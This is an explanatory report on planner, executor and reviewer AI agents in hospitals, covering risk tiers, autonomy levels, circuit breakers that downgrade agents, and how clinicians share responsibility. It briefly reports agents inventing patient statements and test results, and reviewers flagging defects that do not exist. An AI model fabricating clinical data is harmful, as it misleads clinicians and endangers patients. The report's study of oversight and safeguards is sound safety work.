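# Planner, executor and reviewer agents in clinical care, and how responsibility is divided with clinicians

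## The three agent roles and the clinical setting

A planner–executor–reviewer system is clinical software in which several AI agents divide a task. The planner works out the steps, the executor carries them out in the hospital's computer systems, and the reviewer checks them before they take effect. Interest in the arrangement has grown because language models connected to the right software can now order a blood test, book a scan or prepare a prescription. A mistake in any of these can reach a patient.

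### Agents, tool calls and the patient record

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and can call software tools. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) defined agents by the behaviour of the whole system, regardless of the underlying model. They counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties: it worked in several steps, with earlier outputs shaping later ones; it called outside tools or databases as it worked; it kept a memory of the task; or it split the work among several roles. They excluded chatbots that answer a single medical question, which have none of these properties.

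Of the four, tool use matters most for safety. A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a short structured request that names a function and fills in the details, such as an order for a potassium test for this patient at eight tomorrow. Ordinary software runs or refuses the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. This exchange is called a tool call. The model never acts on the hospital's systems directly, and the people who write the software decide which requests go through.

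*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called MIRA that worked in a sealed-off test version of a hospital record system. Its 11 tools offered more than 85,000 options, covering laboratory tests, scans, drugs, operations and admissions. The researchers tested it on 574 past emergency cases, with a second language model playing the patient. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who worked through the same simulation. The cases covered only eight conditions, and no orders were carried out on real patients.

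MIRA's test environment imitated the electronic health record, the digital form of a patient's chart. The US government's eCQI Resource Center, in *Electronic health record (EHR)*, describes it as health information that builds up over time, from one or more visits and across care settings. It can hold notes, diagnoses, medications, allergies, laboratory results and X-ray images. Record systems from different vendors exchange this information through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which many agents also use to read and write it.

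Clinicians, meaning licensed professionals such as doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists, also use the record to place orders. The reference entry *Computerized physician order entry (CPOE)* describes an order as a formal directive that other staff, such as nurses or laboratory and pharmacy personnel, are expected to implement. Because staff act on orders, a wrong order has a more direct effect than a wrong sentence in a note, which may mislead the next reader. Most hospitals now handle orders electronically. *Computerized Provider Order Entry*, a US government guide, defines the practice as entering and sending treatment instructions through a computer application instead of by paper, fax or telephone. When an agent enters an order in that application, its text becomes an instruction for treating a patient.

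### Who does what

Four terms describe the parts of the system:

- Planner: the agent that turns a clinical goal into an ordered list of proposed steps.
- Executor: the agent or program that carries out approved steps in clinical software. It is the only part able to change anything there.
- Reviewer: the agent or program that checks a proposed step and can approve it, return it for correction, block it or escalate it. To escalate a case is to pass it to a higher authority, and finally to a named clinician.
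- Orchestrator: the program or agent that decides which agent acts next and what information it receives.

In this report, "reviewer" always means software. A sign-off is a clinician's approval that the system has recorded, and some actions cannot take effect without one.

Following up an abnormal blood result illustrates the three roles. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) uses the monitoring of warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, as a hypothetical case. In a version with some invented details, a man on warfarin has a routine test of his INR (international normalised ratio), a number that rises as blood takes longer to clot. His target is between 2 and 3, but today's result is 4.6, so his risk of bleeding has gone up.

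The new result triggers the orchestrator, which starts the planner and gives it the man's recent INR values and medication list. The planner finds that five days ago another clinic prescribed an antibiotic known to strengthen warfarin's effect. It proposes that a nurse telephone him today to ask about bleeding, that the laboratory repeat the test in a week, and that his warfarin dose be reduced.

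The reviewer compares each step with the record and the hospital's rules. It approves the telephone call but returns the repeat test to the planner, which corrects the date because the hospital's protocol requires a test within three days. It escalates the dose change to the doctor on duty. The executor then adds the call to the nurse's list and orders the test, but it cannot change the dose until the doctor signs off. The doctor reads the case, decides that the man should also skip tonight's tablet, and signs an amended order.

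The dose change is a high-risk decision because an error could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse or notice in time. Dinc and Ardic also require human consent before any dose adjustment. They list several ways a monitoring agent could still fail. It might send so many alerts that staff stop reading them, miss a critical change because someone set the threshold badly, or fail to report an emergency.

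Parts of the reviewer's job don't need a language model. Checking whether the repeat test is within three days is a deterministic check, meaning that ordinary code applies a fixed rule and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Deciding whether the antibiotic explains the rise requires judgement. Both kinds of verdict belong in the audit record, which stores what the system saw, proposed, checked and did, and what a clinician approved.

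### Where the design comes from

The planner and executor come from research on language-model agents. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, connect today's medical agents with several general methods from 2022 and 2023. ReAct had a model alternate between reasoning and calling tools, choosing each step after seeing the last result. Plan-and-Solve had the model break a problem into steps before working through them. ReWOO, also from 2023, had the model write the whole plan, including the tool calls, before any of them ran.

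Someone other than the planner can inspect a complete plan before it is carried out. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to industrial maintenance by adding a verification layer to ReWOO. A planner and a reviewer together turn an engineer's question, such as one about a faulty chiller, into a set of linked steps before any of them runs.

Accountants and computer security specialists used separate reviewers long before there were AI agents. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines separation of duty as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. Its example is a paycheck, which one person prepares and another authorises. An organisation can enforce this by deciding in advance which roles nobody may combine, or by checking at the time of access, as under the two-person rule. GAO's *Federal Internal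 Control Standards*, from the US Congress's audit office, also lists segregation of duties among its control activities. The planner in the warfarin case is like the person who prepares the paycheck, because it cannot authorise what it prepares. The analogy is weaker when the planner and reviewer are built on the same language model, because they may make the same mistake, whereas two employees bring different knowledge to the job.

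Hospitals have a similar rule, under which junior doctors propose treatment and seniors approve it. Prescribing is also divided. According to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a guide from a US patient-safety service, the clinician chooses the drug and dose, the pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies before releasing it, and in hospital a nurse usually gives it.

These checks have a mixed record. PSNet cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which electronic ordering cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48% compared with paper, but its effect on patient harm is less clear. In usability tests, clinicians easily bypassed safety steps, and too many warnings can lead people to ignore even the critical ones. A software reviewer added to this chain has the same problem.

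Early medical systems were modeled more on hospital teams than on the approval chains used in accounting. MedAgents (2023) had a language model play several specialists who discussed an exam-style question until they agreed on an answer. MDAgents (2024) first estimated how hard a question was, then gave it to either a single model or a group. Both systems answered questions but did not place orders. Later designs were closer to a chain of approval. Xu, Li and colleagues describe systems in which junior agents propose actions, mid-level agents check them for harm, and a senior agent or a human doctor gives final approval.

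### The same names for different parts

Published designs use different terms for these roles. In AssetOpsBench, the "orchestrator" runs the plan, which is the executor's job as defined above, and the reviewer checks only the plan. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical coordination, calls its checking agent a "sentinel", and other papers use "critic".

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes six roles. The planner proposes a next step on a form with fixed fields, including the evidence, the tool requested, the degree of uncertainty and an expiry time. Deterministic rules covering consent, data quality and approval check the proposal. An "execution manager" then runs only tools on a permitted list. The planner cannot grant itself permission, and the hospital can replace the language model without rewriting the rules. All six roles may still be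 built around one model, so the number of roles is a poor guide to how many independent judgements a proposal receives.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a software engineering design with stricter limits on access. The reviewer has read-only tools, checks for a closed list of defects, and may not repair any it finds. It is told that "no defect found" is a legitimate answer and the usual one, which should discourage it from reporting defects that don't exist. Each executor receives only its own task and a fixed paragraph on its limits.

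These differences determine how much protection a design offers. One "reviewer" can stop an order, another can only comment on it, and a third sees only the planner's summary. A hospital considering a product should ask what each part can see and do, whatever the vendor calls it.

### Clinical agents in late 2026

Research systems have advanced, but hospitals still keep them under supervision. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to June 2026, mostly in medical imaging, and sorted it by how far agents may act on a task without sign-off. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent makes suggestions and a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, the agent breaks up the task and uses tools, and a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At the highest level, the agent runs a whole workflow and calls for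 a human only in exceptional cases. They conclude that no current system fully reaches the highest level, and Xu, Li and colleagues likewise found no fully autonomous deployment among the systems they reviewed. Vatsal and colleagues found designs with several agents in about 82% of 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. However, about 59% of the same studies did not address treatment planning or prescribing, where a reviewer would have the most errors to stop.

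Everyday use is more modest. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) mapped agents on the US market and in research, and found that early deployments clustered in administration and that most of the agents had no peer-reviewed evaluation. Hospital executives described a similar pattern in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital group, used an agent to sort IT support tickets, while Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Vendors also use the word "agent" loosely. The product in TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* offers voice search, patient summaries and charting help, and leaves treatment to the staff.

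Even so, pressure to let agents do more is growing. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes agents that already take histories, order tests and formulate diagnoses. It argues that hospitals urgently need a way to accept the safe cases automatically and send the rest to a clinician.

### Two problems to solve

One problem is making the division of work checkable. A diagram with separate boxes for planner, executor and reviewer does not prove that the roles stayed separate on a particular night. Even the strict software workflow described above had gaps. It had no rule for changing the task file partway through a round, yet orchestrators added amendments, which the researchers approved. Its automatic check for out-of-bounds changes could not detect anything written outside one folder.

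In a hospital, such a gap could let through a silent error, which is a wrong output that takes effect without any check or person flagging it. Xu, Ko and Kvedar warn that an agent's early mistake can spread through the steps that depend on it before a human intervenes. A designer therefore needs permissions that the software enforces and an audit record complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened.

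The other problem is deciding who is responsible for the result. Suppose the doctor in the warfarin case had signed a dose that was wrong because the planner missed a second interacting drug. The developer built the planner, the hospital deployed the system and set the reviewer's rules, and the doctor approved the dose, perhaps after spending half a minute on a summary that left out the second drug. Dinc and Ardic want final decisions to stay with clinicians, but that alone does not settle how much responsibility a clinician can fairly bear when the software selected the information on the screen.

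The literature offers little settled guidance on how to divide responsibility. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the allocation unclear and contested. Only 12 of the 58 sources in its systematic review dealt with agents in the strict sense. The others covered related technologies such as chatbots, robots and decision-support tools, or were works of policy, law and ethics.

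## Choosing between one agent and several

A hospital that wants software to follow up abnormal blood results could give the whole job to one agent or divide it among several, as in the warfarin case. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a single agent if one language model does all the reasoning and acting in one loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own work. Dividing the job adds loops and messages between them.

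The main reasons to divide the work among several agents are to get more accurate answers, to handle more tasks at once, and to control what each part of the system may do. Evidence that dividing the work achieves one of these aims does not show that it achieves the others.

### Accuracy: the headache system

A secondary headache is caused by another condition, such as an infection or a tumour, and can need urgent treatment. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for seven warning signs, or red flags, such as a sudden, severe headache. An orchestrator reads the case and chooses which of seven specialist agents to call. Each specialist checks for one red flag and answers yes or no, with reasons.

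The researchers compared this group with a single model that looked for all seven red flags in one step. They tested each with a short question and with a longer prompt containing definitions and decision rules from clinical guidelines. The test set was 90 published cases labelled by two headache specialists. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported flags that were correct) with recall (the share of true flags that the system found) and have a maximum of 1.

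| Model | Single, short question | Single, guideline text | Group, short question | Group, guideline text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Splitting the work did not help by itself. With the short question, the group did worse than the single model in four of the five comparisons. Adding the guideline text lowered the single model's score every time. The two changes helped only when combined, perhaps because each specialist needs the rules for just one red flag, while the single model has to apply all seven sets at once. Llama-3.1-8b still scored slightly higher as a single model with the short question, although the paper's abstract reports that the group performed best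 across models.

The group also did not always improve recall, which a screening tool needs most. With Qwen-30b, the group raised fewer false alarms, but its recall was 0.796, compared with 0.806 for the single model with the short question. All the cases were secondary headaches, so the test gives little evidence of how often the system would flag an ordinary headache. Wu and colleagues consider even the best score too low for clinical use.

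It is also unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work. The group could call the model eight times or more per case, while the single model answered in one step. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem in medical research on agents. Groups usually get more attempts, more text to work with and different prompts, so a better score doesn't show that working together caused the improvement.

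### Comparisons at equal computing cost

A fairer comparison gives the single model a similar amount of compute, most simply by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi, Zhu and Li, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents debating reached 71.5%. A simple vote among the five agents' opening answers reached 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy despite using more compute.

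The other studies mostly had similar results. In 123 comparisons, a group beat one model answering once, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Groups scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't represent the whole field. One of the nine, Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), fixed the number of tokens that each system could use for reasoning. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the usual measure of how much computing they use. Under this limit, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require linking several facts.

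One theoretical reason to expect this is that if every agent reads the same patient record, their messages to each other can't add any information about the patient. Discussion can still help a model use the record better, but it can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this by assuming that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with fixed probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with fixed probability *b*. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the agents' initial accuracy is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so agents that begin at 60% accuracy improve, while agents that begin at 85% get worse.

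An outside check that rejects wrong changes raises the threshold, so discussion can help even good agents. Groups might also gain when their members have different evidence or make different mistakes. *PACE* raises all three as possibilities, but its data do not establish them. Results conflict on whether combining models that make different mistakes helps. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that diagnostic groups gained mainly from combining different companies' models, because models from one company tended to fail on the same cases. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different companies, voting improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, even though their errors overlapped less.

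### What predicts a gain

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and design with matched computing budgets, though none of the six sets of tasks was medical. On financial analysis, a group of agents with a central orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms, because agents could research company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Much clinical work resembles the planning task, since the result of one test often determines which test to do next.

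Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks, and coordination was a heavier burden on tasks with many tools. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. The 45% figure is an average over these tasks and shouldn't be used as a clinical cut-off.

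Some medical results fit the idea that weaker models gain more from working in groups. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, using several agents raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in classifying the cause of a stroke by 39.0%, but raised the larger GPT-OSS-120B's by only 2.5%. For treatment recommendations, however, a very large model, DeepSeek-R1-671B, gained 23.3% in one patient group, nearly as much as a model with 14 billion parameters.

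*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested Manus, a commercial system with a planner, an executor and a verifier. Manus answered 16.1% of 862 very hard medical questions correctly, compared with 28.8% for GPT-4.1 alone. Because Manus is closed-source, it is unclear whether the design or something else caused its lower score.

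OpenManus, an open-source counterpart, allowed a cleaner comparison because it ran on Llama-4, which was also tested alone. On the hard questions, OpenManus raised accuracy from 23.2% to 30.3% but used about 100 times as many tokens. In simulated consultations, its best version reached 60.3%, compared with 51.4% for Llama-4 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenManus could also search the web, which may explain part of any gain.

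These are older models, and stronger ones may leave less room for improvement. Bokov and colleagues tested eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Sol, with the same procedure, in which a panel of simulated specialists wrote and revised a second opinion. The best and worst models' final reports differed by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 3. A hospital that only wants better answers should therefore try a better model before it adds more agents.

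Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Agents*, report one exception, an orchestrated system that outperformed both single agents and other groups of agents. When the orchestrator cannot confirm a diagnosis, it goes back to look for missing evidence, so the gain may come more from better evidence than from discussion.

### Workload: the Mount Sinai study

The best-known result in favour of several agents comes from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and is mainly about workload. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on mixed batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks. The tasks were finding cancer research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes, and calculating drug doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own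 worker agent, which had one tool.

Across four models, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with 80, while the orchestrated group's fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. GPT-4.1-mini did best, with accuracy on 80 tasks of 91.4% for the group and 33.9% for the single agent. With 80 tasks, the single agent used 3.9 million tokens, 65 times the group's roughly 60,000, and took almost three times as long. With five tasks, however, the group took three times as long as the single agent.

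These results show that an agent works badly when 80 unrelated tasks share one prompt. They don't show that the tasks need different agents, because Klang and colleagues did not test running the same agent 80 times with one task each. Ordinary software can do that without an orchestrator that reasons. Each task also had a single correct answer that a computer could score, and none involved clinical judgement.

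Splitting work among agents can also save money by letting cheaper models do the routine tasks. In *Agentic Discovery of Non-Canonical Antimicrobial Peptides with AMPGAN v3*, a drug-design project, the planner generated about 3,700 tokens per run and the executors about 12,600, and only the planner needed a large model. The two single-agent versions generated about 9,900 and 24,800 tokens, all on the large model. The same approach might suit clinical work if the smaller models carry out instructions reliably.

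### Control over permissions and checks

The added control can justify using several agents even if accuracy does not rise. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 orders and 50 of them are wrong. With no reviewer, all 50 take effect. Suppose a reviewer agent would stop 30 of the wrong orders, but also 30 correct ones by mistake. The share of orders that are both correct and carried out would drop from 95% to 92%, so the system would look worse on a simple benchmark. But only 20 wrong orders would take effect, instead of 50. The drawback is that 30 patients would wait longer for a correct order, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

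Liu and colleagues found something similar in practice. They added a filter, also based on Llama-4, to catch invented patient statements and test results. In the best-scoring version of OpenManus, it blocked 367 of 461 inventions across 214 simulated consultations. Those that got through affected 77 diagnoses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between consultations with and without such inventions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the filter's effect. An invented test result in a patient's record is a serious problem for a hospital even if the final diagnosis is right.

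Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than using a filter. A planner without access to the ordering system can't change a warfarin dose, however bad its reasoning. Limiting permissions doesn't always require a second language model, because one agent can propose an order and ordinary code can check it and carry it out. A second model is worth considering only for checks that require judgement.

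Mount Sinai's researchers also argue that splitting work among agents makes errors easier to trace. In *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, Mahmud Omar says of a single agent that "you can't trace where it went wrong". That is too strong, because software can also log a single agent's tool calls. Still, a worker given one short task and one tool is easier to review than an agent given 80 tasks at once.

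### Delay, cost and handover errors

All of this takes time and money. In Liu and colleagues' simulated consultations, the best version of OpenManus took 69 seconds per case and used nearly 12 times as many tokens as Llama-4 alone, which took 32 seconds. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overheads of 58% to 515%, depending on the design. It can also burden patients. *CDPR* (2026), a study of step-by-step diagnosis, found that groups deliberating at every step tended to ask for extra confirmatory tests.

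Each handover between agents can also lose information or leave out a step. The orchestrator in the headache system sometimes failed to call a needed specialist, and Wu and colleagues had to add ordinary code to find and run the missing ones. In an experiment in *PACE*, five copies of a small model each received part of the evidence for a four-option question. After discussion they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same model was right 92.5% of the time when given all the evidence.

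Central checking limits such errors but may not remove them. From the systems' working logs, Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied 17.2-fold relative to a single agent in groups whose members worked without checking one another, and 4.4-fold in groups with a central orchestrator. The groups failed tasks at only roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

### When to choose each design

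The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* recommends agents for cases that draw on several kinds of evidence, where each step depends on an earlier result and a human can inspect the evidence behind the output. A single agent with tools can handle such cases, so a hospital needs a further reason to use several agents.

- **One agent** suits work in which each step depends on the last, the relevant record fits in one prompt, and a clinician reads the output before anything happens. It is also the better choice when repeated answers from one model do as well as a group for the same money.
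- **One agent with a deterministic check and a separate executor program** suits actions whose dangerous errors can be written down as rules, such as a dose above a fixed limit or a test ordered too late.
- **Several agents** suit work that divides into independent parts, or proposals that need a separate judgement before they take effect. The hospital should first confirm that the extra checks catch enough errors to justify the delay, and that information survives each handover.

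## Sorting clinical tasks by risk and setting what agents may do

Before anyone builds a planner or a reviewer, the hospital has to decide which actions the agents may take alone and which need a clinician's sign-off. It should list the actions in each job and score the risk of each one separately, because one job can include actions with very different risks. In the warfarin case, following up a blood result involved a telephone call, a repeat test and a dose change, and the dose change was far riskier than the other two.

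### Scoring each action

Each action gets four scores from 1 to 3, with 3 the worst:

- Severity is the worst harm that a realistic error could cause. A score of 1 means inconvenience or a short delay, 2 means temporary harm, and 3 means death or lasting harm.
- Reversibility is whether staff can undo the action. They may be able to cancel it before it affects the patient (1), treat its effects or wait for them to wear off (2), or do neither (3).
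- Noticing is the chance that someone spots the error in time, which may be good (1), uncertain (2) or poor (3).
- Checkability is how well anyone can tell whether the action is right. A fixed rule may settle the whole question (1) or part of it (2). A score of 3 means that the answer depends on values or on judgements about which experts reasonably differ.

Scorers should rate each action's risk as if no clinician will sign it off. Otherwise the sign-off lowers the score, and someone can later use the low score to argue that the sign-off is unnecessary.

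An action is high-risk if its severity is 3 and either reversibility or noticing scores at least 2. It is low-risk if severity, reversibility and noticing all score 1, and medium-risk in every other case. Adding up the scores instead would be a mistake, because an action that scores 3, 3, 1 and 1 has the same total as one that scores 2 on everything, but only the first could kill someone. Checkability doesn't affect the category, but it helps determine what kind of check the action needs.

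The scores below are illustrative, and a hospital's own clinicians should set them for its own patients.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Noticing | Checkability | Risk | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a referral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Low | Write the draft alone |
| Renew a stable prescription | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Medium | Prepare the renewal for sign-off |
| Order a scan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Medium | Prepare the order for sign-off |
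| Change an anticoagulant dose | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | High | Propose a dose, with evidence, for sign-off |
| Withdraw treatment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | High | Gather records, but make no proposal |

Drafting the referral scores low because a draft has no effect until someone opens and sends it. Sending it is a separate action with a severity of at least 2, since a symptom missing from the referral could delay a diagnosis.

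Renewing a prescription is the easiest of the five tasks to check by rule. Ordinary code can confirm that the dose is unchanged, the blood tests are recent and nobody has added an interacting drug. Renewal still scores 2 for severity because it can keep a patient on a drug that has become unsuitable. A hospital could lower that score by restricting the agent to a short list of safer drugs.

Staff can cancel a scan until it takes place, but they may not realise that it is the wrong one. They can correct a wrong dose of an anticoagulant such as warfarin within days, but the patient may feel nothing before a major bleed or a stroke, and the next blood test may come too late.

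Withdrawing treatment, such as stopping a ventilator, gets the worst score on every criterion. It scores 3 for how hard a mistake is to notice because everyone expects the patient to die afterwards, so the death wouldn't reveal a wrong decision.

*ClinGuard*, the governance framework for clinical coordination, has three similar risk tiers: low for administrative work, medium for clinical work that staff can reverse, and high for acute or irreversible work. By default, it puts specialist referrals in the low tier, transfers from hospital to a nursing facility in the medium tier, and follow-up after heart failure in the high tier. It groups prescription refills with requests for insurers' approval, and these range from low for a routine renewal to high for chemotherapy. When the reviewer finds a fault, it tends to return low-risk proposals for correction, but it blocks high-risk ones more readily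 and sends the case to a more senior person.

A tier assigned in advance can be wrong for a particular patient. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) points out that decisions about a sudden kidney injury depend on changing trends and competing priorities, which alerts with fixed thresholds often miss. The hospital therefore needs triggers that move a case up a tier. For example, a renewal is no longer routine if the patient's kidney function has dropped since the last one.

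### ClinGuard's three autonomy levels

Once the hospital has sorted its tasks, it can set an autonomy level for each. ClinGuard has three, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars:

- At level 0, the agent works in shadow mode, which means that it runs on live cases but its outputs have no effect on care. It drafts actions and the system carries out none of them.
- At level 1, the system carries out an action only after a human approves it.
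- At level 2, the agent acts alone, but only on defined, low-risk administrative work.

In the table above, only the draft referral could reach level 2. The renewal, the scan and the anticoagulant dose would stop at level 1. Withdrawing treatment would have no level, since the agent isn't allowed to propose it.

The hospital grants a level to one type of task, under one version of the rules, in one unit, so success on a surgical ward doesn't qualify an agent for the same freedom in intensive care. Two steps in the same job can also have different levels. In ClinGuard's example of moving a patient to a nursing facility, the agent may become eligible to send the paperwork on its own if every check passes, but a human must confirm the choice of facility.

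Moving up from level 0 takes evidence, as ClinGuard's procedure for setting a confidence cutoff illustrates. Suppose software judges from a patient's notes whether a condition holds and gives its confidence as a number. The hospital starts with a cautious cutoff, such as 0.9, and treats anything less certain as unknown. It records a few hundred cases in shadow mode. Clinicians who did not write the rules then judge a sample, with extra cases from near the cutoff, where mistakes are most likely. The person who owns the rules chooses a final cutoff by weighing missed errors against needless alerts, and records the reason. Irreversible actions need a cutoff of 0.95 or more.

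*ClinGuard* calls a few hundred cases a working minimum, not a validated sample size. That is a small sample for ruling out serious errors. By a standard rule of thumb, if no error occurs in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a serious error, the agent might still make one in about every 100 cases. That rate could be acceptable for paperwork but not for anticoagulant doses.

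### Automatic downgrade

ClinGuard also includes a circuit breaker, a program that monitors two kinds of signal for warning signs. When they appear, it lowers the agent's autonomy level and sends the remaining work to humans.

Some signals come from a single case, such as a message that failed to arrive, a missing acknowledgement or a cluster of blocked proposals. The software assesses these as they occur, aims to lower the level within seconds, and can stop an action already under way. Other signals appear only across many cases, including worse results for one group of patients, a change in the kind of data coming in, staff overriding more alerts, and unusual agreement between the planner and the reviewer. The software tracks these over seven days by default, and can lower the level in response but can't stop an action in progress.

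With the slower signals, it is hard to tell a real decline from one bad day. ClinGuard uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that adds up departures from normal. In an invented example, the reviewer normally blocks four proposals a day, and the hospital tolerates one more. Each day, the software adds the number blocked to a running total, subtracts five, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. It lowers the agent's level if the total passes six. Three days with 7, 7 and 8 blocked proposals give totals of 2, 4 and 7, so the software lowers the agent's level on the third day. A single day with 9, followed by normal days, gives totals of 4, 3 and 2, so the level doesn't change. Lower limits catch a decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

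Whenever the model, the rules or the workflow changes, the old baseline is no longer valid, so the hospital has to measure a new one in shadow mode.

The mechanism has not yet been tested in live conditions. In a laboratory test, the breaker acted within half a millisecond of its trigger, but the time needed to recognise a problem matters far more than the breaker's speed. None of the 674 fully measured test cases reached approval, partly because the test records lacked forms that the rules required. The test therefore shows little about how the system behaves when it allows actions.

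A downgrade also requires people to take over the work. A drop from level 2 to level 1 will leave referrals unsent if the hospital has reassigned the staff who used to send them. The hospital should decide beforehand who will handle these referrals, and test the arrangement.

### The AMA's four questions

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, released a framework on 13 October 2026 for agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework is not binding. As Kallur summarises it in the *National Law Review*, it has four questions for clinicians and hospitals:

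1. **Function: what clinical function does the AI perform?** The answer should name the task, the intended use, the patients and the setting. "Adjusts warfarin doses for adult outpatients" is an answer, while "supports anticoagulation" is too vague to test.
2. **Evidence and risk: how good is the proof that the AI can do the job, and how much harm would a failure cause?** The evidence should cover performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and fit with the hospital's own patients. The worse the consequences of failure, the more rigorous the review should be.
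3. **Authority and oversight: what may the AI do, and under what conditions?** The hospital defines the permitted actions and the human or institutional oversight they need.
4. **Accountability: who is responsible for the AI's risks and outcomes?** Responsibility should follow each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The AMA added a brief on liability on 29 October.

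The AMA recommends revisiting the questions on evidence and authority often, since the answers change as the hospital monitors the system. Risk scores help answer the second question, and autonomy levels help answer the third. But the four questions, as Kallur describes them, don't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of authority, so two hospitals could follow the framework and give the same agent very different levels of authority.

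### Should some decisions always stay with people?

The October principle implies that an agent with a good enough record could be given more authority. Other AMA positions favor limiting AI's authority. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that in August the association insisted that humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes a new policy that rules out licensing AI as a doctor. These positions are partly compatible with the October principle, because a hospital can hand a task to an agent while a licensed person keeps responsibility for it. It remains unclear whether an agent could ever make a clinical decision alone.

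*Beyond the Exam* proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Tests and simulated consultations can show that a system performs like a doctor, but not that anyone can hold it accountable like one, so better scores don't resolve the objection to giving AI this authority.

Computer scientists Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde reach a related conclusion in a paper covered by The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*. They ask whether completely solving one problem would make another disappear. Making a system reliable, for example, would not settle which judgements people may hand to it. In their view, even a reliable system raises an ethical problem if it effectively decides a patient's treatment without meaningful human review.

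One reply is that accountability doesn't require a human decision in every case. An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart without a doctor approving each shock, and the manufacturer and medical team are still accountable for it. A sign-off also doesn't guarantee real human judgement if the clinician has half a minute to read the case. And if agents become safer than clinicians at some task, a permanent ban would harm patients.

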